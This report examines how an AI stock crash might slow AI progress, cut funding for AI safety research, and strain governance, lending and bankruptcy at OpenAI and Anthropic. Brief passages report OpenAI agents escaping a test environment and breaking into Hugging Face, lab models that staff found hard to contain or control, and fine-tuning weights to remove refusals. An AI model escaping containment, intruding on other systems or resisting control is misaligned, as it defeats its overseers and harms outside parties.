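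Economists also disagree about whether extra researchers, human or artificial, can substitute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this in two ways, with opposite results. In the main model, labour substitutes well for computing, but in the other, which allows for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, labour is almost useless without more computing. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the most pessimistic view, because labour produced it without hitting a limit. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing would limit progress later. A crash could make that happen sooner, since artificial researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments.

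### What would soften a slowdown

Chips already installed would keep working in a downturn. A chip bought in 2026 with a five-year life would run until 2031, so total computing capacity would hold up for some years even as its growth slowed. Labs could also train models less often and use more of their computing on each one.

Bankruptcies would move chips to new owners. Transformer suggests that companies with enough money and conviction could buy computing power at a small fraction of its original price and perhaps speed up their own research. The total supply of chips would not grow, but the most determined labs would have a larger share. They could also hire more cheaply, as surviving companies did when skilled developers lost their jobs after the dot-com crash. Transformer still expects a crash to delay AGI overall, because most published timelines don't account for a fall in investment.

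Some rich companies would keep developing AI. Meta's share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg control, so he can ignore other shareholders for longer than most chief executives can. Alphabet can fund Google DeepMind from its advertising profits. If OpenAI failed while Alphabet kept spending, the best models might keep improving at nearly the same rate as before. However, the large technology companies are less able to absorb a downturn than they were before they began borrowing to fund construction.

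Governments might also step in. South Korea's AI funding rose through the last AI winter, and China has strategic reasons to keep paying for AI whatever American investors think. But replacing half of what the four biggest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 would cost about $370 billion a year. A state could more easily protect a few national laboratories, so research would continue but more slowly. China's labs might gain on American ones in a crash by slowing down less, though US export controls would limit how many cheap American chips they could buy.

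Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, would survive the failure of the companies that made them. Universities and small firms could keep adapting them, and users would keep AI's existing capabilities. Better models would still need large training runs, which somebody would have to fund without being able to charge for access in the usual way. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mostly helped developers with a lot of computing power. So open-weight developers would probably close much of the gap to the frontier if it stopped advancing, but they would struggle to advance it themselves.

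### How to recognise a technical stall

If AI progress slowed after a crash, sceptics would blame the technology and the labs would blame their investors. The simplest check is whether progress slowed before the labs cut their experiments or training runs. Computing contracts run for years, so those cuts might come well after the crash, and a shortage of money could not explain a slowdown that began before them.

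The return on a larger training run is a more direct test. In the models that Whitfill and colleagues studied, ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If well-funded labs kept making such increases and got much less, the method would be reaching its limits. If the return stayed the same but nobody could afford the next increase, the slowdown would be due to a lack of money. Comparing labs would also help, since a technical limit should hold back Alphabet as much as a lab that cannot pay its suppliers.

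No single measure would be enough to show whether AI progress had slowed. Someone tracking only OpenAI's pretraining loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that progress had stalled, even though its models were learning to reason. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Tests can also run out of hard questions. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A flat line on such a test would not show whether the models had stopped improving.

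A partial stall may be the most likely technical failure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models might keep improving in those fields for years while hardly improving at work such as choosing a research question. If that happened at labs with plenty of chips, it would be evidence against AGI coming soon, even if models solved open problems in mathematics every month.

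Labs might also slow down on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each lab commit not to pass certain levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A lab that had run out of money could give the same reason for a pause. Outsiders could tell which reason was true only if they knew how many chips the lab had and what it was using them for.

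## What would happen to AI safety research

If a crash delayed AGI by a year or so, safety researchers would have more time to prepare for it, but some of them would have lost their funding. Most independent safety groups depend on donations. Their largest donor gave more in 2022 than in 2021, even though technology shares fell sharply that year. The field is now several times larger, so a loss of funding could affect more researchers.

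### Who pays for the research

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from the grantmaking platform Manifund, updated on 1 November 2026, lists the main donors. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025. These totals are rough because many figures are estimates and some funders give to each other. The table also includes the sources missing from those totals.

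| Source | Latest sums | Link to AI share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million in 2025, about $1 billion expected in 2026 | Partial, through its main donors' technology shares |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025, about $250 million expected in 2026 | Very close, because it mostly owns OpenAI shares |
| Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and Astralis | About $400 million expected in 2026 | Depends on what their donors own |
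| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, $64 million in 2026 | Depends on two technology founders |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Pledges worth far more than all the sums above, for all causes | Direct |
| Frontier labs' own teams | Rarely published | Close, through the labs' revenue and fundraising |
| Governments | £100 million to start Britain's institute in 2023 | Weak |

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They were early investors in Anthropic, but in 2025 they moved that stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit from it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). When Coefficient invests in AI companies now, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This avoids a conflict of interest but gives up the mission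 hedge described earlier, because if those companies boomed, the gains would pay for bed nets instead of safety research.

Coefficient's share of the listed donations fell from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. But Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. A research group that receives grants from both funders may therefore depend on him for most of its budget.

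The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed. Its 26% stake in OpenAI accounts for most of its wealth, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The foundation has committed $25 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, but most of its causes are in health and the effects of AI on jobs and children. OpenAI describes a smaller programme on model safety that will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. If OpenAI's value fell to $500 billion, the foundation's stake would still be worth $130 billion, five times the commitment, but the foundation might not be able to sell it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI itself struggled to find buyers for $20 billion of new shares.

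Anthropic's wealth could change the field most. On 19 November TechCrunch estimated that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were worth $156 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that four days later a lower share price had reduced the value of the same shares to $144 billion. The $12 billion fall is more than six times what all the donors on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The founders have separately pledged shares worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

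Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. A crash this winter would therefore come before they could turn their shares into grants. Even so, a large new source of money would probably remain. If the shares fell 60% below the offering price, the employees' pledges and the company's match would still be worth about $27 billion. If, as a guess, the owners gave away 10% a year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, safety groups would receive about $530 million a year, nearly as much as all the listed donors gave in 2025. The groups would lose most of the growth they had hoped for, but they might keep their present budgets.

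TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The warning is fair for the next few years, but it overstates the present danger, because Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook shares. Meta would lose value in an AI crash but would still have its advertising business.

Outsiders rarely learn what labs spend on their own safety teams. If 5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, the company would spend $265 million a year on safety staff, excluding computing costs. The 5% and $1 million figures are invented, but they suggest that a few labs' spending decisions could matter as much as those of the large donors.

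Government funding depends least on share prices, but some public projects rely on AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. In October Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

### From a donor's loss to a group's budget

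Suppose a donor has $10 billion, of which 70% is in AI shares, and pays for 60% of a research group's $10 million budget.

1. AI shares fall 60%. The donor's $7 billion of AI shares becomes $2.8 billion, so its total wealth falls by 42%.
2. The donor cuts its giving in proportion, and its grant to the group falls from $6 million to $3.48 million.
3. The group loses $2.52 million, or about 25% of its budget.

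The result changes a good deal with the donor's other investments and its habits.

| Change to the example | Group's loss in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The donor's other assets also fall 20% | 29% |
| The donor has only 20% in AI shares, and its other assets fall 20% | 17% |
| The donor has already committed half of next year's grant | 13% |
| The donor cuts grants by 0.4% for each 1% of wealth it loses | 10% |

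Diversifying helps less than a donor might hope, as the third row shows. Reserves protect a group more. With $5 million in reserves, the group in the first row could cover its loss for about two years.

Long grants delay a loss of funding but don't prevent it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, describes recent grants of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist control, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. If Coefficient keeps these promises, a crash in early 2027 would threaten Redwood and Epoch mainly when their grants came up for renewal in 2028 and 2029, and share prices might have recovered by then.

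But the groups would also have grown by then. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety work, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Coefficient is expanding the field partly because it expects other donors to arrive and wants organisations to be ready to use their money well. If those donors do not arrive, groups that hired in expectation of more funding could be in more trouble than groups that stayed small.

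### What donors did in 2022

The last row of the table comes from Open Philanthropy's experience in 2022, before it became Coefficient Giving. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that its available assets lost almost half their value that year, yet it recommended over $650 million in grants, up from about $400 million in 2021. That was still almost 20% less than the roughly $800 million it had planned, which would have been about double its 2021 grants. So each 1% loss in assets reduced its grants by about 0.4% relative to the plan.

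*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explains why a funder might protect research. In theory, Open Philanthropy ranks possible grants by how much good each dollar does and funds the best ones until the money runs out. When its assets shrink, it drops the grants at the bottom of the list. A charity that distributes bed nets can use an extra $10 million almost as well as its first $10 million, so many of its possible grants are near the cut-off, and a small rise in the cut-off can rule them out. A research charity may be unable to find enough specialists to spend a second $10 million well. In that case, its first grant is far enough above the cut-off to be safe, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have made the second even if its assets had not shrunk.

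Open Philanthropy accordingly cut its planned 2022 grants to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell had expected about $110 million to be left over that year but now expected to run short, partly because it had also found more good projects. AI safety is now a much larger part of Coefficient's giving, so protecting it by cutting other programmes would be harder. Technology shares also recovered strongly in 2023, and a donor facing several bad years might have cut more.

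### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Safety groups suffered a much more sudden loss in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Forbes had put the wealth of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $24 billion a few months earlier. His foundation's Future Fund paid for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned as FTX collapsed and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

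FTX's foundation had given out $160 million by September 2022. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* guesses that 50% to 80% of this, or $80 million to $128 million, went to long-term causes. Open Philanthropy had historically put about 30% of its grants into such causes, and the same share of its 2022 total would be about $195 million. On these figures, FTX supplied roughly 30% to 40% of what the two funders gave to long-term causes. AI safety received only part of this money.

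Open Philanthropy started a programme for grantees who had lost FTX funding. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* warned that with more groups applying, Open Philanthropy would have to fund a lower percentage of them and give some projects less. It expected its total grants across all causes to rise from over $650 million to over $700 million in 2023, and an increase of roughly $50 million could not have replaced all that FTX had been giving.

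An AI crash would probably be less abrupt than the collapse of FTX, whose money disappeared within days. Some groups also faced demands to return FTX grants they had already received. The biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that donations from Anthropic employees would not carry that risk, because the employees earned their shares legitimately (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Still, groups that spend pledged money before the donor can sell any shares would repeat the mistake that hurt FTX's grantees most.

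### Ethics and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies cut many jobs in 2022 and 2023, and teams that studied the harm done by their products were cut back or disbanded. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company fired nearly all of a team that studied its algorithms for bias and other harms. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but only seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for AI.

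Microsoft had announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI only two months earlier, and was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. So a company can drop such a team even during an AI boom, if the team earns nothing and can slow down a launch. In a crash, a lab would have the same reason to drop its team, and less money to keep it.

These cuts are only a partial guide to what frontier labs would do. The teams mostly studied bias and harm in existing products, whereas many lab safety researchers help make models follow instructions, which customers pay for. Anthropic also recruits staff and sells its models partly on its reputation for safety. But former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A lab can also lose safety staff when it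 isn't short of money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, before the autumn sell-off.

### Access, computing power and recruits

Some research depends on things a donor cannot buy, such as access to an AI company. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises. Redwood could take part because Coefficient paid its costs and OpenAI gave its chief scientist access. Coefficient's CEO, Alexander Berger, said that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley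 $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

A lab in financial trouble might not invite outside investigators in, because it would have fewer employees to help them and a bad report could scare off investors it needed. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which protects its budget and independence if lab shares fall, but not its access to unreleased models.

Labs can also run short of computing power for safety research while business is good. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. In a crash, labs would have even more reason to give their chips to paying customers.

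Independent groups might find computing easier to afford. Suppose the group in the earlier example spends $4 million of its $10 million budget on computing and $6 million on staff. After the crash, its budget is $7.48 million. If the price of renting chips halves, the same computing costs $2 million, which leaves $5.48 million for staff, only 9% less than before, even though the total budget fell 25%.

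If donors cut programmes that train safety researchers, the supply of new researchers could shrink a year or two later. MATS, one such grant-funded programme, takes about 100 people a year, and over 80% of its former participants now work full-time on AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Many work for AI companies and government institutes, which would then have fewer trained applicants.

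### How a crash could help

Money may not be the main limit on safety research. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account. If this is still true, Coefficient's donors could lose part of their fortune without cutting any grants. But both claims come from people who were recruiting, and Coefficient has since increased its giving so much that it may have less idle money.

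A crash would also put engineers and researchers out of work. Safety groups now have to raise salaries to compete with the labs for them, and could hire for less if the labs stopped hiring. But some of the new hires would need training first, and a group that had just lost a quarter of its budget might not have anyone to spare to train them.

The value of extra time depends on how much AI progress slows. Suppose AGI is three years away and the AI safety field does 100 units of useful work a year, or 300 in all. If a crash cuts yearly work by 25% and delays AGI by one year, the field does 75 units a year for four years, which is still 300. Without the delay, it does only 225. This measure is crude, because a year of work on the most advanced models may be worth more than a year of work on today's. The sell-off of autumn 2026 brought no sign of a delay in AGI's arrival.

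Demand for some safety work would also continue. A business that pays people to check an AI system's output wants fewer errors, whether or not it expects AGI. Companies would still need to stop agents from leaking data or breaking into other systems, and regulators would still need tests for products already on sale. A struggling lab might put more effort into reliability to keep customers who can leave at short notice. But such work helps with catastrophic risks only if its methods also apply to much more capable systems, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

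### Which research is most exposed

By Berger and Favaloro's reasoning, funders would first cut activities that they can easily expand or shrink, such as small grants to beginners. BlueDot has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each, and a funder could halve such a programme without closing an institution. New organisations are also at risk, especially those that have hired quickly and have only one donor.

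Theoretical work on controlling AI far more capable than humans is at risk for a different reason. No customer needs the results yet, and if expectations for AI fell, fewer donors would believe that anyone would need them soon. Research on unreleased models would suffer if labs stopped granting access, even if the researchers were well funded.

Established groups with multi-year grants, government testing, and work on reliability and security should do better. Researchers who study open-weight models could continue even if the models' makers went bankrupt. Transformer expects groups that call for a halt to AI development to receive little Anthropic money, so they would lose little if Anthropic's shares fell. Donors with Anthropic shares are more likely to support alignment research and outside evaluation, so those fields stand to lose the most expected growth.

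Research topics might change more slowly than budgets. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that funding for a topic and researchers' attention to it often come years apart. Some researchers would keep working on a topic after its funding ended, as neural network researchers did in the last AI winter. New money might also take years to revive a topic that researchers had left.

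### What funders and labs could disclose

Most of the uncertainty about these losses comes from information that somebody already has. A few figures would settle much of it:

- what share of each large donor's wealth is in AI and other technology shares, and how much of its promised grant money it has already set aside
- how many months each research group could operate on its reserves, and what share of its budget comes from one original donor, including money that passes through other funds
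- how many safety researchers each lab employs, and how much computing they use
- how many pledged Anthropic shares the owners have irrevocably given away

The Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna, had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024 and spent $377 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. At that rate, the assets would last about 21 years. They would last about four years at $2 billion a year, the amount Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026, and a little over two if they first lost 42% of their value, as in the worked example. These estimates leave out the couple's other wealth and Coefficient's other donors.

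## How AI companies would be governed under financial strain

A lab's directors can cut safety staff, release a risky model early or sell the company. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body set up to protect the public chooses most or all of those directors. But neither body funds its lab. In a crash, the investors, suppliers and lenders who do could gain more influence than their shares give them.

### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

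Both labs are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people each company affects.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven, and the founders control the vote for the other three |
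| What outside investors can vote on | They cannot choose directors | Public shareholders share 49.9% of the general vote; Amazon, Google and other suppliers hold non-voting shares |
| Who decides whether to release a model | The chief executive or someone he designates | The prospectus does not clearly say |
| Who can stop a release | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board, through its power over management |

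In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any restriction on its governance rights.

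The main weakness is that many of the same people sit on the boards of both the OpenAI foundation and the company. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, was already not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

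Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares the company issues. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They do not manage the company or set its strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they pick.

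Anthropic's trust is weaker than its four board seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) writes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In early October one of the four seats was empty, so the board had three trust directors and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). In a crisis, the trust would need to fill such a vacancy quickly.

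### When revenue falls short

When a company misses an internal target, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026, nobody gains new legal rights and the directors' duties stay the same. But OpenAI's chief executive is responsible both for the revenue shortfall and for whether a new model is safe enough to sell. Under the company's safety framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and he decides. The safety committee can overrule him, but only if it chooses to intervene.

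A revenue shortfall could cost Anthropic financing as well as sales, because Google can tie some of its promised funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). That danger receded in November. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private sale of shares, more than the $70.7 billion in commitments due within a year.

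Safety frameworks already have some legal force in California, where SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the watchdog group Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, noted how little the law requires: a company writes its own plan, may change it, and must be honest about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earns in ten minutes. A lab that wants to release a model early can amend its framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

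### Raising money at a lower valuation

Investors who buy into a struggling company usually ask for extra protection, such as a first claim on the proceeds of a sale, a veto over new borrowing or a seat on the board. OpenAI's foundation would have to agree to the board seat, because it appoints every director as long as it holds a special class of shares, whatever the size of its stake. Selling $20 billion of new shares at a valuation of $500 billion would reduce that stake from 26% to about 25% without affecting the foundation's power to appoint directors.

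Even when a board has full legal authority, investors can refuse to invest and staff can leave. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A later review found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust, not safety, so the episode did not test a safety decision. It did show that employees and investors without legal authority could force a board to reverse its decision, even at a fast-growing company. A board that needed $20 billion within weeks would be less able to resist such pressure.

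Anthropic can sell more shares on the stock market without giving up control. It warns public shareholders in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. This protects directors whether they turn down revenue for safety or neglect safety. A low share price could hurt the company more through its staff, who are paid partly in shares, than through shareholder votes. Employees also have special voting shares, which they lose if they join a competitor.

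Shareholders can sue if they think directors have struck the wrong balance between profit and public purpose. In Delaware, they must together own at least 2% of a private company. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion. At Anthropic, about 24,000 shares at the offering price would meet the $2 million threshold. Shareholders could argue that the company spent too much on safety as easily as too little, although judges mostly defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

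### Lenders' conditions

Loan contracts contain covenants, conditions such as keeping a minimum amount of cash or staying below a debt limit. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can often demand immediate repayment, but it usually offers a waiver in return for higher interest or more say over spending. Lenders can therefore influence a company even if they hold no voting shares and it has never missed a payment.

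*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) examines the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Between 10% and 20% of them reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year. Those companies then cut investment and acquisitions, and replaced their chief executives more often. An AI lab that cut investment could end up doing smaller training runs, and a new chief executive might have different views on safety.

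Anthropic's chip lease with Broadcom shows how a contract can make financial strain more expensive for an AI company. Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of its rent with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. After three years, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

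Directors of a struggling but solvent Delaware company still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and lenders have only the rights in their contracts. The company's safety framework does not bind its lenders. Lenders could insist on spending cuts without mentioning safety, and managers would choose what to cut.

### Sale or merger

Directors must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. At Anthropic, this normally means the trust's directors and the founders would both have to agree. The company's pre-listing charter also required it to warn the trust before transferring a majority of its shares or a sufficiently capable model. OpenAI's foundation could replace directors who supported a sale it opposed or who refused one it wanted.

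Directors of an ordinary Delaware company that sells control for cash must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also weigh its purpose, so they could probably accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. Courts have hardly tested this, and a board with many unpaid suppliers might not want to take the legal risk. The buyer could replace the old safety framework with its own, provided that it complied with SB 53 and any other law that covered it.

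A buyer might avoid a merger vote by hiring a company's staff and licensing its models instead of acquiring it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI company, and paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued to exist without the people who had built those models. If a rival did this to a frontier lab, the trust or foundation might be left in control of a company with few researchers.

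### Insolvency

A lab that could not pay its debts would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code. Creditors then have to stop collecting while the company reorganises or looks for a buyer. The managers usually stay, but they must run the company for the benefit of its creditors as a whole, and a judge has to approve any major sale.

Whoever lends the company money to keep operating often has the most power, because that lender can set a budget and deadlines. OpenAI's costs were about $7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so it could not go long without such a lender.

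The trust or foundation would formally keep its votes. But creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf, which would make it risky for directors to refuse a high bid for the sake of the mission. It is unsettled how this fits with OpenAI's promise to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Creditors would probably challenge the promise, and the attorneys general would probably defend it.

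An AI company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy must still obey state law, and the pause on debt collection does not stop governments from enforcing safety rules. California could therefore hold a bankrupt lab to its published safety framework. Voluntary promises that go further, such as reserving computing power for safety research, lack this protection, and creditors could ask the judge to stop the spending.

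### What would happen to model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes and fit on a single drive. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and can usually train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

If an AI company went bankrupt, its model weights would be company property, protected mainly as trade secrets, and a lender might already hold them as collateral. The company would normally invite bids and ask the judge to approve the best one, and the buyer would receive the weights free of most old debts. It could also license copies to several buyers if that raised more money. Companies that already had a licence could usually keep using the models, so Microsoft would not lose its rights to OpenAI's technology just because OpenAI went bankrupt.

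The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through a comparable sale in 2025. Bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman to advise the judge when a sale threatens customers' privacy, and one examined the sale of 23andMe's DNA data. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder eventually bought the business for $305 million. There is no such ombudsman for the sale of technology that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, though a government could object in court.

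SB 53 regulates companies that train frontier models, so it might not cover a buyer that only ran the weights. Even a company that trained such models would not have to publish a framework if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of $500 million a year or less.

If the buyer were foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the sale, even in bankruptcy, and the president could block it. After the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it following such a review, while an American company bought the part that worked for the US government. Some foreign buyers must notify the committee in advance if the company they are buying has technology that needs an export licence. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May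 the government said it would rescind the rule. The protection that the committee's review gives to model weights therefore depends partly on the export rules in force at the time.

An American buyer would not face this review. Antitrust officials would examine a large purchase, but their job is to protect competition, so they might prefer a new owner with no experience of AI to an established lab with a good security team. The company would also need to guard the weights during the sale, when it would be short of cash and losing staff.

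### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

Economists have tested whether companies become less safe when they run short of money. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) compared the accident records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small. The effect was modest, with accident rates rising on the order of 5% after margins fell by five percentage points.

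Poor management might cause airlines both to lose money and to have more accidents, so the link could be partly coincidental. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, addressed this problem more directly by matching injury records from individual American workplaces with the owners' accounts. They then looked at changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety, such as those from a temporary 2004 tax cut that let multinationals bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell when companies received extra cash and rose when they lost it. Companies whose debt differed by a typical amount had injury rates that differed by several percent.

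These results make it likely that financial pressure weakens safety at AI labs too, but they give little indication of how much. A percentage measured at profitable airlines cannot sensibly be applied to OpenAI, whose adjusted margin was −109%. Airlines also have inspectors, insurers and decades of accident data, and passengers avoid an airline that crashes. An AI lab has fewer of these restraints, and much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who were never its customers. Averages also don't capture the case that matters most for AI, in which a company skips an essential safeguard just once.

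A later airline study, Phillips and Sertsios (2013), found that service, measured by lost bags and late flights, got worse when airlines were in financial distress but improved once they were in bankruptcy. Service quality is not the same as safety, but the months before a lab files for bankruptcy, when managers are trying to avoid it and no court is supervising them, may be more dangerous than the bankruptcy itself.

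### Labs loosened their rules while money was plentiful

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category of severe risk. In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not make a more powerful model safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one to produce regular risk reports, arguing that a pause by one lab would mostly help less careful rivals. Google DeepMind moved partly the other way in September 2025, when it expanded the risks it watches for to include harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown.

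OpenAI made its change around the time it raised up to $40 billion, and Anthropic made its own in the month it raised $30 billion, so a shortage of money cannot explain either decision. Fear of losing to competitors is a better explanation, and companies have that fear in booms as well as busts. Anthropic keeps the same position in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow the development of its strongest models only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

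The conflict between safety and revenue has since sharpened. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at both labs no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

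Axios's account does not show what share of staff hold these fears. If the fears are justified, each lab has an expensive model that it should not sell. A lab with plenty of cash can afford to wait, but one that is missing its revenue targets would be tempted to release the model, or to use it internally to speed up research, where customers would never see the risks.

### How a shortage of money could restrain a lab

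Lenders or investors could also force a lab to cut its research computing. That would slow its work on more dangerous models but would not reduce the risk from dangerous models that already exist. Anthropic might cut other things first, since it considers AI that improves AI essential to its survival.

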